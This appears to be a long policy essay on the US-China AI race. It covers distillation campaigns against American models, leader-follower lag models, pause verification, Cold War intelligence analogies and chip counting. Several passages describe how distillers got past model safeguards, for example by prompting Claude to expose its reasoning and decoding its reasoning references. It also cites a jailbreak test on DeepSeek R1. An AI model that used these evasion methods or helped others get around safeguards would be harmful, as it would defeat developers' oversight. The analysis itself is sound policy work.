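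Open weights now also carry a good deal of knowledge from China to the United States. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* cites a count in which Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis of 69 percent of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1 percent two years earlier. The American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its own model, Inkling. Sequoia invests in companies that benefit from cheap open models, but its Thinking Machines example is specific. American developers would also lose a source of knowledge if both countries stopped sharing open weights.

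A follower also benefits because matching any capability gets cheaper over time. According to Abiri, training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 in 2022, a fall of roughly 70 percent a year. If that rate continued, a follower with a ninth of the leader's budget could afford the leader's present model in a little under two years, even if its budget never grew. This assumes the follower obtains the cheaper methods or discovers them itself.

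DeepSeek is the usual example of such savings. Abiri compares its training cost of about $6 million with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, though he adds that the full cost of development was probably much higher. American security agencies object instead that the $6 million figure leaves out the cost of data DeepSeek got from American models.

### Distillation through false accounts

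To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks, saves the answers and trains another model to reproduce them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Strictly speaking, distillation uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that American companies do not give customers the information this requires, so outsiders have only the text to work with. The most valuable text is the model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, because the model being trained can learn from it how to tackle similar problems.

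Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so Chinese developers go through proxy services known as "transfer stations", which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described about 24,000 such accounts. Its later *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed far more traffic to Chinese developers. The earlier figures below come from SCSP, which compiled Anthropic's disclosures up to June.

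| Company | Exchanges with Claude disclosed by June 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

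The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures should not be added together. All the figures are Anthropic's own counts, and the company wants tougher laws against distillation.

However, its account of the methods is detailed. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Claude normally returns only a coded reference to its full reasoning. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. In one ten-day period, Moonshot also passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as its own Kimi model's. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company.

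Better defences seem to have moved some of this activity elsewhere. Z.ai wanted to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5 but gave up because of its safeguards. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. So one developer's safeguards achieve little if a competitor leaves a comparable model exposed. This is a good reason for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share information about suspicious accounts, as they now do through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

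Some Chinese access to American AI is lawful. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a *Financial Times* report covered by 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) ("Tens of thousands of fake accounts launch 'distillation attacks'"). The Pentagon has listed all three parent companies as linked to the Chinese military. American rules blocked direct access to a few of the most capable models, including Fable, but did not stop Chinese-owned companies from buying access to others outside China.

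### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

The American government has taken the strongest position. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the "core" of model development at six Chinese companies. The agencies say distillation shortened development considerably and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5.

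Some of the details are hard to accept as written. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Perhaps the agencies meant later updates of DeepSeek's models. The timing also makes the claim about K3 questionable, because Fable 5 became public only in June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot sent requests mainly to Opus models, and it mentioned only one distillation case that involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The agencies may have evidence they cannot publish, but their published evidence does not show that distillation was the core of K3.

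Lambert makes a technical case against the agencies' view in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to contribute to K3's training. He also says developers use copied answers mainly early in the training that follows basic training. They might collect about a million prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate them, which gives it a start in a new field such as research physics. A long process of filtering, correction and reinforcement learning follows. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lambert expects imitation to contribute less as developers put more effort into this later stage.

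*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the American developer Zyphra, supports him from experience. It says that Zyphra distils other models too, mostly because this is much cheaper than paying people to write examples. The large gains come from reinforcement learning. If Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could hire Chinese experts to write the data, though this would cost more and take longer.

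In August, Lambert could still describe the amounts taken in some of the known cases as very small. The September figures weaken that point. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges far exceed a million prompts, though a single programming task can take dozens of exchanges and Alibaba used some of the 151 million for other purposes. Anthropic also reports that distillation produced significant improvements in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. It has not published enough detail to show how much distillation would reduce a follower's lag.

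*Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a post in another newsletter, Interconnected, argued that independent companies such as Moonshot distil because they lack data, whereas large technology groups can draw on data from their own businesses. Alibaba, one of the largest groups, later turned out to have run the biggest distillation campaign. Either its own data were less useful for training than the post suggested, or distillation was so cheap that even a company with plenty of data wanted more.

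Some Chinese sources support Anthropic's position. Its May paper cites a state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which China's AI companies depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who said it let them avoid building their own data pipelines. Ding, in ChinAI, doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. That may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether distillation works.

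Benchmark scores can't settle the dispute because, as SCSP acknowledges, they don't distinguish what a company copied from what it invented. A better test is what happens when companies find it harder to access the models they distill. Z.ai released GLM-5.5 late, and people partly blamed stronger American defences, which suggests that losing access delays a company by at least some months. But this is only one case, and Chinese companies were also losing access to rented chips at about the same time. On the present evidence, distillation gives followers a cheap and quick start in each new skill, but they still need compute and competent engineers to reach the level of K3. Gan's 81 percent covers every kind of spillover, so it doesn't measure how much Chinese companies owe to distillation alone.

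### Theft and hiring

An equation in which the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each month doesn't account for theft of model weights. A follower that stole the leader's best model would have its capability the same day, if it had enough chips to run it. But the weights don't contain the method for making the next model, so without better research of its own, the follower would start to fall behind again.

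Stolen research secrets have a slower and perhaps more lasting effect, because they help the follower build its own models. The best-documented case in Abiri's article is a 2023 breach of OpenAI, in which an intruder obtained internal details about its AI development. The defences still appear unsettled. In August 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility.

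A follower can gain knowledge legally by hiring a leader's engineers, who remember which experiments failed even if their contracts forbid them to take documents. Abiri points out that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their first degree in China, and that people with AI skills change jobs often. That figure shows where the researchers studied, not where they work. Many of them are part of the reason America leads, so restricting them could slow American research more than it reduced the flow of knowledge to followers.

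### Does automated research widen a lead?

So far the follower has been chasing a leader whose research depends on people. If AI systems build better AI systems, a leader with better models can use them to improve its models faster. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound because more chips allow more experiments, and the better models that result help run the next experiments.

Gan's equation for the leader has the same structure:

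dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is the leader's total compute and x is the share it uses for research on capability. The exponent ε sets how quickly the returns diminish. At Gan's value of one half, nine times the compute makes research three times as fast. φ(F) is the feedback from AI to research, which makes the same compute ten times as productive by the end of the scale.

At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on the capability scale, with about 15 months for the first half and three for the second. A follower that stays a constant number of months behind therefore falls further behind in capability. When the leader reaches 1, a follower six months behind would be where the leader was at month 12, or about 0.29. Spillover could not prevent this, because it supplies 10.6 percent of the gap each month, which is never more than about a tenth of the scale, while the leader covers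 about a third of the scale per month near the end.

Such a gap might not last. Once the follower's own models are good enough, its research speeds up too, so it could go through the same acceleration later. If progress also slowed at the top, the gap would shrink again. The leader's advantage would have been very large but temporary, and its importance would depend on what the leader could do in those months, including whether it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

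Much of this depends on how far AI research has been automated. IFP divides that research into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. The evidence of automation is stronger for engineering. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, has been doubling about every seven months. In a long-running Anthropic test, the company's models now speed up AI training more than people do when given the same amount of time.

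Taste is harder to measure. In one project, models proposed and tested their own ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They achieved a 97 percent improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar period of five to seven days. The result is impressive, but the comparison was very small, and the problem had a score that the models could try to raise. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

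Progress at the frontier has not clearly accelerated yet. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. AI might be doing more of the research while something else limits its speed. IFP suggests that data may be in short supply, and that skills learned on checkable problems, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier ones. If each advance is harder to find than the last, even full automation might only maintain the present rate of progress, in which case the leader would not pull away.

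Abiri objects that rivals imitate advances before they can produce a lasting lead. He is mainly arguing against the belief that countries should give up safety rules to gain speed, and he points out that China closed most of the gap during 2024 despite having about a tenth of America's computing infrastructure. Measured by users' votes, the American lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

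Abiri's evidence is weaker than it looks because it relies on voting percentages and an old, easy test, both poor measures of a lag. His figures also stop just after DeepSeek released R1, when the gap on Epoch's index was close to its narrowest. It had widened again by November 2025. Abiri has shown that a lead in ordinary AI development can shrink within a year, but not that followers could copy a leader whose AI was making a year's progress in a month or two.

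They could copy even less if the leader kept its best models to itself. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. But followers don't need the leader's best model to speed up their own research. Alibaba used Claude to help build the environments in which its models practise tasks, and to study new model designs. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. In Gan's terms, this makes a follower's research more productive than its own models would allow. A follower at 0.3 on his scale that could use a model at 0.6 would double its research productivity without more chips.

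Automating AI research therefore makes access to the leader's models more valuable to a follower, and also gives the leader more reason to withhold them. A company that withholds its best models gives up sales. IFP warns that it may also gain a large advantage over everyone outside the company, which would include the public and the country's allies.

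## Why a lead does not end the need to watch rivals

If automated research could widen a lead until no follower could catch up, the leader might see little point in keeping track of its rivals. Hardly anyone recommends this outright, but several popular arguments for a lead seem to imply it. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to produce better algorithms and then "a durable lead in AI itself". It also expects stronger models to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, which would extend the lead to other technologies that armed forces need. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the leader's economy would leave the others far behind within a decade. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If all this is right, a rival's research matters less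 each year and eventually stops mattering.

But whether a lead compounds depends on the rival's speed as well as the leader's, and the leader directly knows only its own. The ratio of compute is a poor substitute for knowing the rival's speed. In 2026, the best measurements put America's lead in public models at four to eight months, so anyone who trusted the figure of one to two years would have overestimated it by at least half. Even a compounding lead would determine only who has the better model, and a leader needs to know more than that.

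### Dangers that remain when a country is ahead

Rivals keep developing AI after another country takes the lead, and they can keep some of their models secret. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models it has not made public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Alex Stamos, once Facebook's security chief, thought it quite possible that the Chinese had excellent private models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Neither gave evidence of a particular model, and the shortage of chips limits how good one could be. But a developer willing to neglect its public projects can concentrate scarce chips on a secret one. Axios also reported that even public Chinese and Japanese models had improved faster than intelligence agencies anticipated.

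A rival that stole a model's weights could erase a lead overnight, and estimates based on public releases would not show the change until the rival released something. Even if the rival later fell behind again, it could do serious damage with the stolen model in the meantime.

Some capabilities are also dangerous no matter who leads. A model that can break into a power company's network threatens the company even if two others came first. A lead gives defenders time to repair the flaws such models could exploit, but they can plan how to use that time only if they know roughly when it will end. For models like Claude Mythos Preview, the lead may be eight to 11 months if scaling01's projections are right. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months rather than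 years away.

A follower's model may also be easier to misuse than the leader's was. Anthropic cites a CAISI test that used a common method of getting round models' safeguards. A version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. If developers publish the weights of such a model, nobody can recall it.

A trailing developer can also lose control of its own system. Gan treats this as a separate source of catastrophe. He borrows a scenario in which an unrestrained leader, considered alone, has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe before its AI surpasses human scientists. That figure is an assumption, and the more useful result is how the risk divides between the two countries:

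| What the leader does | Total risk | From the leader | From the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67 points | 13 points |
| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% | 19 points | 10 points |
| Slows as much as it can while staying ahead, with a quarter of its compute on safety | 67% | 4 points | 64 points |

In the last row, the leader has made itself very safe, but the world is still in great danger because the follower has more time to cause a catastrophe. (The points do not add up exactly because of rounding.) All three rows assume that whoever finishes first can also end the danger from the other country. Without that assumption, the risk with a 12-month pause rises from 29 to 94 percent.

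Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, but nobody knows the true figure. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, but some may have done tests without publishing them. A leader worried about accidents would want to know about any such tests, and a ranking of models would not reveal them.

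New followers also appear. In June 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, which switches between publicly available models. Sakana says this can match Mythos "without the risk of export controls". The Italian company Domyn announced an open model for all 24 official languages of the European Union and has built a large supercomputer with Nvidia. Japan and Italy are allies, so neither company is the kind of rival that worries Washington. But if Sakana's method works as well as it claims, an authoritarian state could copy it without a large training run, and counting that state's chips would not reveal the resulting capability. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect more governments to want AI they control as the technology becomes an instrument of national power.

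### How soon a paused leader must find out

A leader that has stopped to make its systems safer has the least room for ignorance. Gan considers a leader and a follower that have both agreed to pause, after which the follower resumes work in secret. The leader is still ahead when it restarts if

min{D + ℓ, R} < T

- D is the detection delay, from the start of the secret work until the leader discovers it.
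- ℓ is the response delay, the time the leader then needs to restart its own research.
- R is the time remaining in the agreed pause. When it runs out, the leader restarts whether or not it has discovered anything.
- T is the follower's catch-up time to the leader's frozen position.

The left side, the smaller of D + ℓ and R, is how long the leader stands still while its rival advances. R is large for most of a long pause, so the condition is that the detection delay plus the response delay (D + ℓ) must be shorter than the catch-up time (T). Once the leader knows, it has T − D left to act, and this response window must be longer than ℓ.

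But the catch-up time, T, shrinks as a pause goes on. A pause stops research on capability, but companies keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A secret project that begins a year into the pause therefore starts research at twice the speed of one that begins on the first day, although the gap in capability is the same. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 10.25 after six months, 8.61 after a year, 7.10 after 18 months and 5.74 after two years.

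Suppose a pause is to last five years, and the leader needs four months to detect cheating and another three to respond. If the follower starts cheating at month 12, it needs 8.61 months to pass the leader, so the leader restarts with about seven weeks to spare. If the cheating starts at month 24, the follower needs only 5.74 months and passes the leader more than five weeks before the leader can restart. The same detection and response times become too slow soon after month 18. For cheating that starts at month 24, the leader would have to detect it within 2.74 months if it still needed three months to respond.

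The scheduled end of the pause helps only when it is very near. In Gan's example of a three-year pause, the remaining time and the catch-up time are both 4.2 months at month 31.8, and only after that is the remaining time shorter. In a five-year pause, that point would come later, probably in the last few weeks.

Rivals that are closer in strength have less time. The table gives catch-up times in months for followers that all start six months behind but differ in the speed of their own research:

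| When the cheating starts | Own research at 13% of the leader's speed | At 27% | At 42% | Same compute as the leader, no spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12.0 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Month 12 | 8.61 | 5.91 | 4.61 | 2.37 |
| Month 24 | 5.74 | 3.55 | 2.60 | 1.22 |

Parrack's compute ratio would put China between the 27 and 42 percent columns, so a leader that needed seven months to detect and respond would be safe at the start of the pause but not a year later. If export controls slowed the growth of China's compute, the time available to detect and respond would shrink more slowly.

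The harm a follower could do once ahead is less clear. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause passes the paused leader. The leader still reaches the top of the scale first, 3.6 months after it restarts, because the follower has nothing left to copy once it is in front and its own research is slow. So the condition matters most if a country can do something irreversible with a temporary lead, such as attacking its rival's networks. Gan also assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms. In practice it does, and a leader that restarted after each one would rarely stay paused for long.

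### What a leader that keeps moving must know

Gan shows that a leader can slow down, though not stop, and stay ahead as long as it still advances at least as fast as its rival would without spillover.

In the earlier example, the follower is six units behind and gains 0.8 units a month from spillover and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader slows from one unit a month to 0.5, the gap shrinks towards 2.25 units and stays there. The follower never overtakes the leader, but if the leader then stopped, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of 12. If the leader slows to 0.1 units a month, below the follower's own research speed, the follower passes it after about 16.5 months.

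The leader has to know how fast its rival would advance without help, which published measurements of the lag don't show. A follower that stays six months behind might be doing research at 13 percent of the leader's speed, with copied work making up the difference, or at 71 percent with no copied work. Both would look the same on Epoch's index until the leader slowed down or stopped the copying.

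Gan's model also gives the minimum share of compute a leader must devote to capability research to avoid eventually losing its lead. This minimum is 50 percent, the share a racing leader would normally devote, multiplied by the square of the follower's relative research speed. For a follower at 13 percent of the leader's speed, the minimum is 0.86 percent of the leader's compute. For one at a third of the leader's speed, it is 5.6 percent. A leader that wants to use its lead to proceed more cautiously therefore needs a much better estimate of its rival's speed than one racing at full speed, which easily exceeds either minimum.

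### The bomb that came early

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, a clearer lead than anyone now has in AI. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the agency's forecasts of a Soviet bomb became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 analysts expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later. Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified records on the test, notes that the same CIA office gave mid-1953 again on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion.

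The analysts' main reason was uranium. America controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, while the Soviet Union had to use ore that was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium. America and Britain had bought up other sources, and Western governments had restricted exports of equipment. The analysts believed these restrictions were working, and they used America's wartime project as a timetable.

The analysts also had evidence that they were wrong. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American production was three to five tons a year, and calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work. Each month's shipment was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts calculated that known Soviet uranium reserves could not support a programme of that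 size, and they trusted their estimate of the reserves over the calcium report. But the Soviets had been mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about since 1946. Spying on the American project had also saved the Soviets a year or two.

Poor uranium ore handicapped the Soviet Union, just as the chip shortage caused by export controls handicaps China, but it was a poor guide to when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb. Someone who estimates Chinese AI progress from legal chip supplies could be misled in the same way, especially if SemiAnalysis is right that smugglers have delivered roughly a million chips.

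The Americans avoided a longer surprise because they had built a detection system without waiting for the forecasters. In 1947 General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, assigned the air force to detect foreign nuclear activity, and by spring 1949 aircraft were routinely collecting air samples over the North Pacific. According to a declassified account at the National Security Archive, this was two years before anyone expected them to find anything.

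On 3 September 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The US detection system had already raised 111 alerts, all with natural causes such as earthquakes. Further flights, British samples and rainwater collected by the US Navy confirmed that this alert did not have a natural cause. On 9 September, the CIA's director reported "abnormal radio-active contamination" to President Truman. Laboratories found that the bomb had used plutonium and dated the explosion to within a few days. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Burr thinks Stalin was probably stunned, since he did not know that America could detect a test.

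The detection was an impressive success, but it came too late to be a warning. The first sample arrived five days after the test and about four years after Stalin had ordered the programme. Gan counts the detection delay from the start of the secret work, so the air force's system would have failed his condition badly.

### The missiles that were not there

Eight years later American analysts made the opposite mistake. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country was mass-producing such missiles, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history that the agency later declassified, compare the forecasts of early 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis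 showed the Soviets had:

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| 1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| 1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Analysts had plenty of evidence that the Soviets were testing missiles but none that they were deploying them. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, calculated that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers and should have left many traces. The Air Force replied that the other agencies were failing to find them. Neither side could prove its case because spy planes had photographed only part of the country.

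Bird and Bird observe in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, the service that stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force. In August 1960 it expected 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, while the CIA's director expected 400 and the Army and Navy 200. All of these estimates were too high, but their order suggests that self-interest influenced them.

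That same month, the first successful film from an American CORONA satellite gave more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for America and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. By September satellites had found three missile complexes, all still under construction. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), the agencies cut their count of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force still believed there were about 50.

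The new estimate forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the true number was 91. The Soviets had decided to build only a few of their first missiles, which were huge and could not stay fuelled for long, and to wait for a better design. Bird and Bird conclude that the missile gap favoured the United States by 1961, and probably had since 1959.

America's alarm therefore outlasted any basis for it by at least two years. It persisted because Washington had poor information about the Soviet Union, despite watching it as hard as it could, and better information corrected the mistake. Washington had filled the gaps in its evidence with a belief about uranium in 1949, and with Khrushchev's boasts and the Air Force's fears in 1960.

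### Where the comparison with AI fails

Training an AI model produces no evidence as distinctive as a nuclear test or a missile site. Aircraft can collect dust from a nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, and analysts can count launch pads in satellite images. Satellites can also see a large data centre, but the images don't show whether its chips are training a frontier model or recommending videos. There may also be no single event like a first nuclear test. Capability rises in steps, and a developer may take months to learn what its own model can do.

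AI is also easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Spies shortened the Soviet bomb project by a year or two, but the Soviets still had to mine uranium and build reactors. A thief with a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. In Gan's example, a leader has months to act, whereas the Soviet bomb took four years after Stalin's order.

Other differences make rivals easier to watch. Stalin's government published almost nothing about its nuclear work, while Chinese companies compete for customers and release many of their models. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release. Public models are therefore unlikely to cause a surprise on the scale of 1949, at least while Chinese developers keep releasing their best ones. A secret model could cause one, and the methods for finding such models are much less mature than air sampling was.

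### Threat inflation and adoption

Some critics fear that watching a rival makes people exaggerate the threat. The missile gap supports this concern. Officials leaked alarming estimates, opposition politicians used them against President Eisenhower, and after 1957 the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Clancy and Naugle warn that arms races may follow if governments base their decisions on how their AI compares with a rival's. Their model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it shows how this could happen but not how likely it is.

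Watching a rival can also cause trouble. Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet complaints and hopes for arms control. After the flights resumed, the Soviets shot down a U-2.

But intelligence also ended the missile gap. According to Bird and Bird, the revised estimates gave Washington its first sound basis in more than seven years for planning what weapons to buy, and exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a crisis over Berlin. A government that stopped watching its rivals would still hear boasts and rumours but could not check them.

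The critics have a better case where nobody can check the estimates, and AI may be harder to check than missiles were. Bird and Bird explain that in 1960 analysts had to prove that large numbers of missiles did not exist. Satellites made that possible by covering more than half of the likely areas. No similar survey could show that China has no secret frontier model, so an official who insisted that it had one would be hard to refute. The best protection is probably to get estimates from several bodies with different interests and publish the range. The agencies shared such a range internally in 1960. American politics now has powerful interests on both sides, since some companies gain from fear of China and others want to sell it chips.

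A different objection is that research is the wrong thing to watch. If armies take years to absorb new models, as the specialists in The Cipher Brief believe, it matters more who is using AI well. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* argues that success will depend more on using AI than on being first, but it still advises Washington to "keep a close watch" on developments in China and Silicon Valley to avoid a surprise.

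The missile gap suggests that the objection is partly right. The analysts' worst error was to infer from successful tests that the Soviets would deploy the missile widely, and someone who infers military power from benchmark scores could make the same mistake. Watching how rivals adopt AI would correct it. Adoption is slow and visible in contracts, training exercises and new units, so noticing it several months late may not matter much. But a small team could use a new hacking model within days of finishing it, and by then it would be too late to start watching the research.

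## How foreign AI development is monitored

Outsiders can judge how far a rival has got by examining its finished models or by tracking the chips, power and people that go into making them. A new data centre may be visible more than a year before it produces a model, but interpreting it takes more guesswork than examining a finished model. Nearly all the publicly available work is about China, and private research groups do much of it.

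### Counting chips

Analysts who count chips work mostly from documents, such as sellers' accounts, customs records and the prospectuses of Chinese chipmakers that plan to list their shares. They convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* did this for the chips Chinese companies had obtained by roughly the end of 2025:

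| How China gets the compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented in other countries | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. The figure for Chinese-made chips depends on whether Huawei's products reach their advertised speeds, which ChinaTalk considers an open question. Peak speed is also an imperfect measure. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 15 percent of an H100 by peak speed, but it may be better at running a finished model for users.

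Analysts estimating how many chips are smuggled have to guess how much of the trade goes undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations to the end of 2025 and gets nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be about 375,000 if investigators had found 80 percent of the trade, and three million if they had found 10 percent. Epoch considers that whole range plausible and uses a middle value of 25 percent, partly because authorities detect about that share of tax evasion. After allowing for false allegations and making a second estimate from the number of dealers in China and their sales, it arrives at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A single case can change an estimate substantially, as when ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

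Customs records offer another check, because the exporting and importing countries should both record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, since customs offices may classify the same goods differently.

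Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in the count. ChinaTalk estimated the figure from tender documents and reports on particular sites, then added an allowance for what it had missed. It asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, but none would say. American companies therefore hold some of the information that would most improve the count. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to identify their customers.

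ChinaTalk's total has some support. A colleague, Nick Corvino, independently reached nearly the same number by working from the compute needed to train and serve China's models. One reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

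The range is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, and the total would reach them only if every error went in the same direction. If the errors were independent, a range of about 2.2 to 4 million would be more accurate.

These counts also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about two and a half times a year, and smuggling cases often become public long after the chips have left. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat even verified figures for Chinese AI systems as a lower bound.

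### What those chips could train

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. The total is

C = N × s × t

where N is the number of chips, s is the speed each one achieves in practice and t is the length of the run in seconds.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 20,000 H100s two years. This implies a speed of 7.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 80 percent of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit numbers, which is generous. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* implies a speed about 60 percent higher, which an H100 could reach only with less precise arithmetic. At Parshall's speed, one chip performs 6.9 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. The table shows what China could do in a 100-day run, in units of 10²⁷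 FLOP:

| Share of its chips in one run | If China has 1.8 million | 2.8 million | 4.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 9.6 | 16 |

The answer varies by a factor of 2.7 depending on the number of chips, and by a factor of 17 depending on the share of them a developer could use together. The low end of that share, three percent, is roughly the size of one large Huawei site, while the high end, half, would require several competing companies to pool their chips. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use rented chips abroad for large training runs because the connections are too slow, though a reader replied that China's rules on exporting data were a bigger obstacle. If ChinaTalk is right, every figure in the middle column falls by more than a third.

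Knowing who controls AI chips and how the chips are being used would help more in monitoring foreign AI development than a better chip count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not how they are used, and most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on.

### Data centres seen from above

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, researchers find the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, measure them, and estimate how much power the site can use. They check the result against permits and company statements.

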